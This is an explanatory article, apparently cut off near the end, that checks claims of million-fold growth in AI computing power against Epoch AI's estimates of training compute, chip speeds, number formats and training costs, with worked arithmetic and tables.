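# Has AI computing power grown a million-fold, and were developers surprised by what it produced?

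## The claim and the units needed to check it

Compute is the amount of calculation used, or available, to train and run AI systems. *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated page of statistics from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes scale as the dominant factor in AI progress. Developers have trained models with more compute, power and data, and the models have performed better. Two common claims are that compute has grown a million-fold and that developers are surprised by what their systems can do.

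Three statements about the growth sound alike. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, told London Tech Week in 2025 that AI had advanced a million times in ten years, a remark reported in Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'*. In his March 2026 keynote, he said he believed computing demand had grown a million-fold in two years, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). A month later, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, wrote in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026) that the compute used to train leading models had grown a trillion-fold since 2010.

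"AI," "computing demand" and "training compute" refer to different things. In the London remark, "AI" could mean chips, whole computers or the models themselves, and Tom's Hardware noted that Huang did not elaborate. Computing demand is the compute that users and developers would use if they could get it, so it can grow much faster than the supply of computers. Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, and outsiders can estimate it for each model.

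The claim that developers were surprised is usually made without any of these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, makes a version of it when it says that how and why models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. Suleyman, by contrast, writes that although AI's progress has consistently amazed him, the capabilities "seem quite easy to predict" once one looks at the combined trends in hardware and software. The claims about million-fold compute growth and developer surprise need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other.

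### Units of calculation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication, such as 2.5 × 1.2. Suleyman pictures it as a clerk pressing the equals key on a calculator once. FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, much as miles measure the length of a journey. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed.

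Suleyman puts the speed of NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the total computation used to train the largest models of 2025 at more than 10^26 FLOP. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 of them would need just under twelve days (calculated from these figures). Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

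A chip's FLOP/s also depends on the number format. Computers store numbers in a fixed count of bits (binary digits), and a chip can usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Developers once trained models with 32-bit numbers and have since found that 8 bits, or even 4, are often enough. A chip's advertised speed can therefore rise a good deal just because the maker quotes it in a shorter format. To adjust for this, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the bit width, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations.

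The usual unit for the computing capacity of whole companies or countries is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by an H100's, so a chip with twice the H100's rate counts as two. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Total world capacity had passed 15 million by the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. These figures are based on theoretical peak rates and don't measure how much useful work the chips do.

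### Training, inference and tokens

Training sets a model's internal numbers from data. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A company might train a chatbot for months, then run a little inference each time a user asks a question. Training compute is the total FLOP used in the final training run, which excludes failed runs, small experiments and all later use of the model.

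Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word answer is about 1,000 tokens. In his March 2026 keynote, Huang used $3 per million tokens as an illustrative price for one tier of service. At that price, the answer would cost about 0.3 cents. More tokens require more inference compute, and a model that writes out long reasoning before it replies can use many times more tokens than one that answers immediately.

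Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, such as the token that follows "The capital of France is". In post-training, developers shape the model for tasks, for instance by rewarding it when its code passes a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. An estimate that covers only pre-training therefore leaves out more of the work on a recent model than on an old one, which matters when comparing training runs across years.

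A frontier model is one of the most capable or most compute-intensive models at the time of its release. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Growth at the frontier is therefore measured across a changing set of top models, and the average model may use far less compute.

### How long a million takes

A million is about 20 doublings, since 2 multiplied by itself 20 times gives 1,048,576. It is also six multiplications by ten, which yields a short formula. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, the number of years it needs to grow a million-fold is

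years = 6 / log₁₀(g).

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes about 8.6 years (6 ÷ log₁₀ 5).

In November 2024, Huang gave a special address at SC24, a supercomputing conference in Atlanta. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's SC24 special address hints at a new era in computing* (2024) covered the event. According to a machine transcript by UniScribe, he said that the industry's current trajectory scales computing power fourfold a year, "projecting a million-fold increase over a decade". The arithmetic is correct, since ten successive fourfold rises give 1,048,576. But he was projecting from a rate and offered no measurement of a past decade.

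Installed capacity has grown more slowly. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports growth of 3.3× a year since 2022, based on a trend Epoch fitted to the amount of AI compute sold each quarter. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. At those rates, a million-fold rise would take between 9.8 and 13.9 years (arithmetic).

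According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. The 3.3× figure is the growth rate of the total stock of chips, which each quarter's sales add to. If sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow toward that rate.

| Growth per year | What grows at this rate | Doubling time | Years to a million (arithmetic) |
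|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI | 5.2 months | 8.6 |
| 4× | Computing power, as Huang projected it in 2024 | 6 months | 10.0 |
| 3.3× | World AI computing capacity since 2022, Emberson | 7 months | 11.6 |
| 2.5× | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter since 2024, Epoch AI | 9 months | 15.1 |
| 1.41× | Anything that doubles every two years | 24 months | 39.9 |

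Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound into very large differences in total growth. Growth of 5× a year gives a nearly ten-million-fold increase over ten years, while 2.5× a year gives about a 9,500-fold increase. Huang's figure for demand implies growth of a thousand times a year, which works out to a doubling about every five weeks, far faster than any measured rate in the table.

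### Moore's law as a yardstick

Speakers often compare AI's growth with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Strictly, the law does not describe speed, and The Chip Letter points out in *'There's a new law going on'* that one common measure of processor performance has lagged the transistor trend for more than a decade. When people talk about AI, though, they usually use "Moore's law" to mean the ordinary rate at which computers improve.

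Huang gave that ordinary rate as a hundred-fold per decade at SC24, and again as "about 100x" in the conversation covered by The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO*. That rate requires a doubling every 18 months, which gives 6.7 doublings in a decade, and 2 to the power 6.7 is about 100. Doubling every two years gives five doublings and a factor of 32. Both periods are in use, and Suleyman uses two years in one passage and 18 to 24 months in another. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law* gives a doubling every year, which would make the factor 1,024.

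So the growth that Moore's law predicts for a decade can vary 32-fold, depending on the doubling period. Huang's choice of 18 months makes his claim look less impressive than a two-year period would. Million-fold growth in a decade is 10,000 times the hundred-fold growth that 18-month doubling gives, but about 31,000 times the 32-fold growth that two-year doubling gives. In the conversation that The Decoder covers, he also called AI's pace "easily Moore's law squared". Squaring a hundred gives 10,000, so reaching a million in a decade requires cubing it.

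### Four questions for any growth figure

To check a figure like this, a reader can ask which quantity grew, where it started and ended, and whether someone measured the growth or only asserted it.

The choice of quantity alone can change the answer. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that work through a task in many steps, had grown 4.6× in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6×. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. In his SC24 address, Huang uses the same million-fold figure for his projection of computing power, the scaling of language models over the past decade, and the fall in the cost of computing. In *AI Will Drive Scientific Breakthroughs, NVIDIA CEO Says at SC24*, he dates the fall in cost from the start of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming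 platform, in 2006. A million-fold change over the 18 years to 2024 works out to about 2.2× a year. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* claims a thousand-fold gain in the inference speed of a single chip over a decade.

The earlier the starting point, the larger the growth factor. Suleyman starts with early deep-learning models at 10^14 FLOP, and growth from there to 10^26 FLOP is a factor of a trillion. Epoch AI starts its trend for language models in 2020 and gets a factor of about 10,000. The two figures are consistent because the leading models of 2020 already used far more compute than those of 2010.

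The end point needs the same care, because some figures count only existing computing power and others include what is planned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports Suleyman's end point, judging that the largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. For data centers, the gap between existing and planned capacity is wide. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the size of Colossus 2. A growth factor that ends at Hyperion therefore includes capacity that Meta has not finished building.

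Figures described as "measured" are usually estimates, because chip makers and AI developers keep many of the relevant numbers private. Epoch works from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. It has the most confidence in its estimates for NVIDIA and the least in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. Still, it publishes its method and margin of error, so others can check both. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Huang said that inference was about to go up by a billion times. His host, the investor Brad Gerstner, repeated the figure as a million, and Huang corrected it to a billion. Neither man gave a start, an end or a source in that exchange, so others can't check either figure from it. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, which is more than four years of growth at 5× a year.

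## Growth in the compute used to train models

AI companies keep the details of training private, so outsiders estimate most figures for training compute from the little a developer has disclosed. An estimate can start from the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Estimating from the size of the model

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the internal numbers adjusted during training. An article on the arithmetic behind AI in the Italian magazine Internazionale compares them to knobs. The knobs start in random positions, so at first the model's predictions are only guesses. The model receives part of a sentence and predicts the next token. The training program then turns each knob slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process is repeated for trillions of tokens.

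The amount of calculation per knob and per token is small and nearly constant. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations. Working out which way to turn the knob takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That puts its training compute at about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's table of notable models lists 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

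Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters, meaning those used for each token. According to Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, one such model, Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, and the first three stages of its training used 33.55 trillion tokens. Applying the formula to these figures gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all trillion parameters by mistake would give 2 × 10^26, nearly 29 times too much.

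The formula also leaves out some of the compute used in post-training, such as the compute a model uses to write attempts at coding problems before the training program can reward them. The formula can't be used when a developer discloses neither the parameter count nor the token count, which is now common for frontier models.

### Estimating from the chips

The alternative is to work out how much calculation the hardware could have done:

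training compute ≈ chips × speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training calculations. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other. Developers seldom publish utilization figures. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models when it studied the causes of compute growth, and these rose slightly, by about 1.1× a year.

Compute totals also depend on how operations are counted. According to Our World in Data, a website that republishes Epoch AI's figures, the total for each model covers pre-training and fine-tuning. The total is not adjusted for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total for the same run.

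### The GPT-6 Astra run

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026, shows how much guesswork the second method can involve. The chip count has the best support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Developers train most large models on GPUs, a type of chip.

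In the article's headline, Huang counts 100,000 GPUs, but in its text he counts 100,000 server racks, each of which would hold 72 GPUs. The rack figure can't be right. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the power draw of one such rack at about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would need about 14 gigawatts. The largest AI data centers are only now approaching one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI.

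Suppose, then, that 100,000 chips ran at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, with 35% utilization, for 100 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The speed, utilization and duration are assumptions. Infobae reports that training lasted between 90 and 120 days but gives no source. Suleyman puts the speed of NVIDIA's B200 chip, from the same generation, at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 10% lower than the speed assumed here. The table shows how much the estimate changes when the inputs vary within a plausible range.

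| Case (100,000 chips in each) | Speed per chip, FLOP/s | Utilization | Days | Total FLOP (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.25 × 10^15 | 30% | 90 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| Middle | 2.5 × 10^15 | 35% | 100 | 7.6 × 10^26 |
| High | 2.5 × 10^15 | 45% | 120 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

The total could be higher still if OpenAI did part of the run in 8-bit numbers, because the chips could then have performed up to twice as many operations in the same time.

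Internazionale's estimate is nearly 10^27 FLOP, about a third above the middle case. A small change in assumptions, such as 120 days at 39% utilization, would account for the difference. The two estimates therefore agree about as well as anyone could expect, but they may not be independent, because anyone estimating Astra's compute would probably start from the same public chip count.

Huang has said that the next run will use 400,000 GPUs. With the middle case's other inputs, that run would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Infobae notes that he gave neither a start date nor a duration. OpenAI has released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists among the models Epoch AI tested in November 2026. The figures here are for the first Astra model only.

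### From GPT-1 to Astra

A million-fold rise is easiest to see in OpenAI's GPT models. Internazionale gives estimates for five of them, and Epoch AI's table of notable models adds GPT-3 and GPT-4.5.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Multiple of GPT-1 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | 280 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 17,000 |
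| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 140,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 12 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 10^27 | over 50 million |

OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five years after GPT-1 and trained it with more than a million times as much compute. Astra, a later model in the series, used more than 50 million times as much as GPT-1.

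The calculated yearly growth rate depends heavily on which two models one compares, so a correct figure can make growth look fast or slow. Training compute grew about 18.5× a year from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but only 3× a year from GPT-4 to Astra (about 48-fold in three and a half years). Over the whole period from GPT-1 to Astra, it grew 8.7× a year.

Most of the difference comes from GPT-1, which was a small model even for 2018. Epoch AI estimates that ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition model published a month earlier, used 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 480 times as much as GPT-1. GPT-4 used only about 2,400 times as much as ResNeXt-101. The first GPT models grew so quickly partly because OpenAI was catching up with a scale others had already reached.

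The increases between models have also shrunk. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT release up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern, but it came out in 2025 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Astra reached a total of about 10^27 FLOP a year later. Two version numbers after GPT-4, OpenAI had still not completed another hundred-fold increase.

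The estimates could be substantially wrong. GPT-2 is seven years old, yet Epoch AI puts its training compute at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP and Internazionale at 5 × 10^21, a 2.6-fold difference. The Astra estimate could reasonably be off by at least as much. If it were off by a factor of three in either direction, Astra's compute would be between about 19 million and 170 million times GPT-1's. Growth would be between 7.6× and 9.9× a year since GPT-1, and between 2.2× and 4.2× a year since GPT-4 (arithmetic). Even with an error of that size, compute would have risen more than a million-fold over eight years, but it would be hard to tell whether growth has slowed since 2023.

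### Trends across many models

Researchers get a steadier rate by fitting a trend to many models. They plot the logarithm of each model's training compute against its publication date. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the yearly growth factor.

In an early and influential analysis, OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, or about 12× a year. The runs ranged from AlexNet, an image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays Go. If that pace had continued until September 2026, the largest run would have needed about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, about 500,000 times the estimate for Astra (arithmetic).

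In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found a much slower trend, with the compute used to train notable models growing about 4× a year from 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. A model counted as notable if it had a paper with more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a well-known test, was historically important, or was used significantly in a product. The study fitted separate trends to different groups of models, including those among the ten largest at their release.

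| Models in the sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Ten largest at release | After 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |

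Epoch AI summarized these as growth of 4 to 5× a year. The exception is the 9.5× for language models, which has the same explanation as GPT-1. Language models started small and grew quickly until about 2020, when they became as large as the largest models of any kind. After that, they grew about as fast as other frontier models.

The study also found strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggested, though it said it was not confident, that researchers in the early 2010s were using much less compute than they could easily have had, so they had plenty of room to expand. On this explanation, training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters of chips, which take longer to build.

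The size of the slowdown depends on whether one includes AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master. Most of their compute went into simulating games, and Epoch AI left them out because they distorted the trend. Including both lowers the estimate of growth after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year. Epoch AI's later table of notable models puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute. OpenAI's well-known estimate was a factor of more than 300,000, a roughly 200-fold difference. The two organisations may have disagreed about whether simulated games count as training.

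More recent data give similar rates. A fit to the 428 models in the table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, gives growth of 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. The summary at the top of the same page gives 4.4×. A model's date explains only about 60% of the variation in compute. Among models from the summer of 2025, for instance, the table lists a Google DeepMind weather model at 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP and xAI's language model Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, about 50,000 times as much.

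Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 gives a growth rate of 5× a year since 2020 for frontier language models, in line with these results. The accompanying total of roughly 10,000-fold describes the trend for the five largest models, and growth at exactly 5× a year would take 5.7 years to reach it. A July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary gives an interval of 4× to 6× a year. Compounded over the same 5.7 years, those rates produce increases of about 2,800-fold and 28,000-fold.

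The 2024 study tested its conclusion by projecting from GPT-3 how much training compute the largest models of 2023 would use. Growth of 4× a year would give 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5× would give 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25, between the two. Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, also fell between the two projections for its date.

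For Grok 4, in July 2025, the same test gives predictions of 3.7 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the model's estimated training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP again lies between them. For September 2026, the predictions are 1.9 × 10^27 and 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic). Astra, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, is below both. If Astra were the largest run so far, the record would only have doubled in the 14 months since Grok 4.

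Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026, a year after its release. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because another company may have trained a larger model without disclosing it. But it means a rate of 5× "since 2020" should not be read as a measurement of the past year.

### Chips, time and money

Training compute grows when developers use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI estimates that more chips account for about 40% of the growth since 2018 among the ten largest models, and about 48% among the five largest. It attributes about a third to longer runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips.

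The three causes multiply together, so these are shares of the logarithm of the growth. If training compute grows 4.2× a year, the shares work out to yearly growth of about 1.8× in the number of chips, 1.6× in the length of training runs, and 1.5× in chip speed.

Of the sources of compute growth, longer training runs are the most likely to hit a limit soon. Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods and finish at about the same time with a better model. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, compute growth would slow unless developers added chips faster. If Infobae is right that Astra took three to four months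 to train, OpenAI could still more than double the length of its runs before reaching the limit.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5× a year. Compute has grown 5× a year, so each dollar has bought about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before. This is close to the yearly improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar, which Epoch AI separately measured at 1.49× for the period since 2023.

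These rates imply that a million-fold rise in training compute would raise the cost of a run about 47,000-fold, so most of the increase comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reaches the same conclusion for the whole period since 2010. Suleyman recalls authorising one training run even though he realised it would cost more than all of his team's previous experiments combined.

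Infobae reports an operating cost of $500 million to $1 billion for Astra, based on $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. That range roughly matches the cost of running 100,000 GPUs for 90 days at the lower price ($540 million) and for 120 days at the higher price (about $1.01 billion). The estimate covers only GPU time for the final run, not building the data center, paying the researchers or running earlier experiments.

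Those experiments can use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. On that budget, the final Astra run would account for only 1 to 2% of the year's total. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Budgets like these also cover running models for customers, so their growth does not measure how fast training runs are growing.

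### A trillion since 2010, or a million since 2015

Suleyman gives a much larger figure than any of these, a trillion-fold rise since 2010, from 10^14 to more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 support the end point.

The starting model is harder to identify because he doesn't name it. Epoch AI's table has five models from 2010. The smallest, a neural network from the University of Montreal, used 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. The largest, a language model from Johns Hopkins University, used 5.4 × 10^16, about 150 times as much. Training compute grew 1.4 trillion-fold from the Montreal network to Grok 4, or about 9 billion-fold if the Johns Hopkins model is the starting point (arithmetic).

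The Johns Hopkins model is the fairer starting point for a claim about frontier models, because the start and end points should both be the largest models of their years. The trend studies also imply growth of less than a trillion-fold. The 2024 study's rate for the ten largest models, 5.3× a year, compounds to about 73 billion-fold over 15 years, and the top of its interval, 5.7×, to about 220 billion-fold. Trillion-fold growth would require 6.3× a year. Suleyman's figure is probably too high by a factor of ten to a hundred, although some small early model may well have used about 10^14 FLOP.

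All of these totals are far above a million, so a million-fold claim must start from a later date. In Epoch AI's table, the largest training run up to the end of 2014 used 3 × 10^20 FLOP, for a language model called SNM-skip. The largest up to June 2025, when Huang made his London remark about a million-fold advance in ten years, used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 3. That is a 1.2 million-fold increase in a little over ten years. If Huang meant the compute used in the largest training runs, his figure was about right.

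## Growth in the speed of chips and the size of AI computers

Much of the rise in training compute came from developers spending more on chips. Huang has usually credited better technology instead, and he has named a different mix of technologies nearly every time he has made the million-fold claim.

### How the claim changed

In March 2022, Huang told an NVIDIA conference that "accelerated computing, at data center scale and combined with machine learning" had sped up computing a million-fold, according to BigDATAwire's *Nvidia CEO Touts a 'Million X' Speedup in AI* (2022). Accelerated computing means using specialised chips such as GPUs for work that general-purpose processors would otherwise do. Including machine learning makes the claim much broader. One of Huang's examples was FourCastNet, an AI weather model that he said makes predictions 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a conventional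 simulation. Much of a gain like that comes from replacing a long calculation with a short one, which would help even if chips had not improved.

On an earnings call in February 2023, he spoke only of language models. He said NVIDIA had made "large language model processing a million times faster" in a decade through new processors, systems, links between chips, software frameworks and algorithms. PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT*, which reported the call, noted that it wasn't clear how anyone would measure this. The starting point is also unclear, because the decade began five years before GPT-1.

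A year later, at the World Government Summit, Huang said that NVIDIA had advanced both computing and AI a million-fold in ten years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says $7 trillion isn't needed for AI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was reportedly seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion for chip factories. Huang replied that computers would become a million times faster again, so the world would need fewer of them than people assumed.

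In January 2025, he said that the marginal cost of computing had fallen a million-fold, over 20 years rather than 10, according to PC Gamer's *Jen-Hsun reckons Nvidia has driven the 'cost of computing down'*. In London that June, he said only that "AI" had advanced a million times. In a video for the March 2026 keynote, he credited NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin platform with "40 million times more compute in just ten years", according to NVIDIA's transcript (2026).

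Growth of 40 million-fold in ten years works out to 5.8× a year, compared with 4× a year for a million-fold. Huang gave the million-fold figure for ten years in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which would fit steady growth. But the increase in the ten-year figure from one million to 40 million within nine months suggests that NVIDIA had started counting something else.

### The speed of a single chip

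Chips have become faster partly because NVIDIA redesigned them for AI. As Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, an ordinary core on these chips does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017, NVIDIA added tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Each first-generation tensor core could multiply two 4 × 4 grids of 16-bit numbers and add a third grid in one cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. This made AI faster because neural networks' computation consists largely of such multiplications.

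Using shorter numbers also raises a chip's quoted speed, because the circuits that process them take up less space. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit numbers to its chips in 2016 and for 4-bit numbers in 2024. This source of growth will run out soon, because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching a single bit.

Since 2020, tensor cores have also been able to run faster when many of the numbers in a calculation are zero, a property called sparsity. If at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, as in 0.7, 0, 0, −1.2, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero, so NVIDIA can quote twice the speed. Models that don't fit this pattern run no faster.

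Because of these choices, the same figure can refer to two different measurements. The H100 runs at 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers, or 1,979 if one assumes sparsity. It also runs at 1,979 with 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, the figure Epoch AI uses to define an H100-equivalent.

Tom's Hardware's article on the 2024 claim compares the 16-bit speeds of two NVIDIA chips, 125 teraFLOP/s for the V100 in 2018 and 1,979 for the H200. That is a 16-fold gain, but the H200 figure includes sparsity, which the V100 could not use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) leaves sparsity out and puts xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 H100s and H200s, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 teraFLOP/s per chip. On that basis, speed grew about eight-fold from the V100 to the H200 in six years, doubling every two years.

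According to the Tom's Hardware article on the London remark, NVIDIA claimed that its 2024 B200 chip had 20,000 times the inference performance of its 2016 P100. But the article lists speeds of about 20,000 teraFLOP/s for the B200 and 19 for the P100, a ratio of only about 1,050. Someone probably mistook the B200's speed for the ratio, since NVIDIA elsewhere claims a thousand-fold gain for a single chip.

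Even the 1,050-fold gain compares the B200's speed with 4-bit numbers to the P100's speed with 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the B200 runs at about 2,250 teraFLOP/s, the figure Suleyman gives. The P100 runs at about 21, judging by NVIDIA's figure of 170 for a computer with eight of them. On that basis, the gain is about 106-fold in eight years.

The gap is even wider for NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin. NVIDIA gives its 4-bit inference speed as 50,000 teraFLOP/s, while Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, lists 4,000 for 16-bit numbers. A chip would normally run about four times as fast on numbers a quarter as long, but Rubin runs 12.5 times as fast, apparently because NVIDIA designed it mainly for short formats.

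| Chips compared | Number format | Speeds, teraFLOP/s | Gain (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and H200 | 16-bit, with sparsity for the H200 only | 125 and 1,979 | 16× |
| V100 and H200 | 16-bit, no sparsity | 125 and 989 | 7.9× |
| P100 and B200 | 16-bit and 4-bit | 19 and 20,000 | 1,050× |
| P100 and B200 | 16-bit for both | 21.25 and 2,250 | 106× |
| P100 and Rubin | 16-bit and 4-bit | 21.25 and 50,000 | 2,350× |
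| P100 and Rubin | 16-bit for both | 21.25 and 4,000 | 188× |

As with models, a trend across many chips is more reliable than a comparison of any two. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied the data-center chips that NVIDIA released from the mid-2000s through 2025. Without sparsity, speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. At those rates, speed grows about 127-fold and 63-fold in a decade. The 16-bit gain is close to Huang's hundred-fold figure for Moore's law, and a million-fold gain would need another factor of nearly 8,000 from other sources.

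Researchers disagree about how quickly AI chips are getting faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a claim about the pace of NVIDIA's chips, because it compares 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones, which makes it nearly double their own estimate. But their rate for 16-bit numbers, 1.62× a year, is still well above the 1.38× that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips in general. Over a decade, the two rates give 127-fold and 25-fold growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that lower estimates give too much weight to seldom-used chips and count tensor operations separately. The higher rate probably fits frontier AI better, because Pilz and colleagues also find growth of 1.6× a year per chip in the leading AI supercomputers.

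A chip's speed depends on how fast it can fetch numbers from memory as well as how fast it can do arithmetic. The fetching rate of NVIDIA's chips has doubled only about every 3.3 years, which is roughly eight-fold growth in a decade. A program that moves a lot of data therefore speeds up much less than the chips' arithmetic does.

### From one computer to 1,900 racks

The keynote's claim of 40 million is easier to check than the others because the same video gives speeds for the first and last computers. NVIDIA introduced the DGX-1, a computer with eight P100s, in April 2016. It ran at 170 teraFLOP/s, which TechSpot identifies as a 16-bit speed. A Vera Rubin rack has 72 Rubin chips and runs at 3.6 exaFLOP/s (3.6 million teraFLOP/s) with 4-bit numbers.

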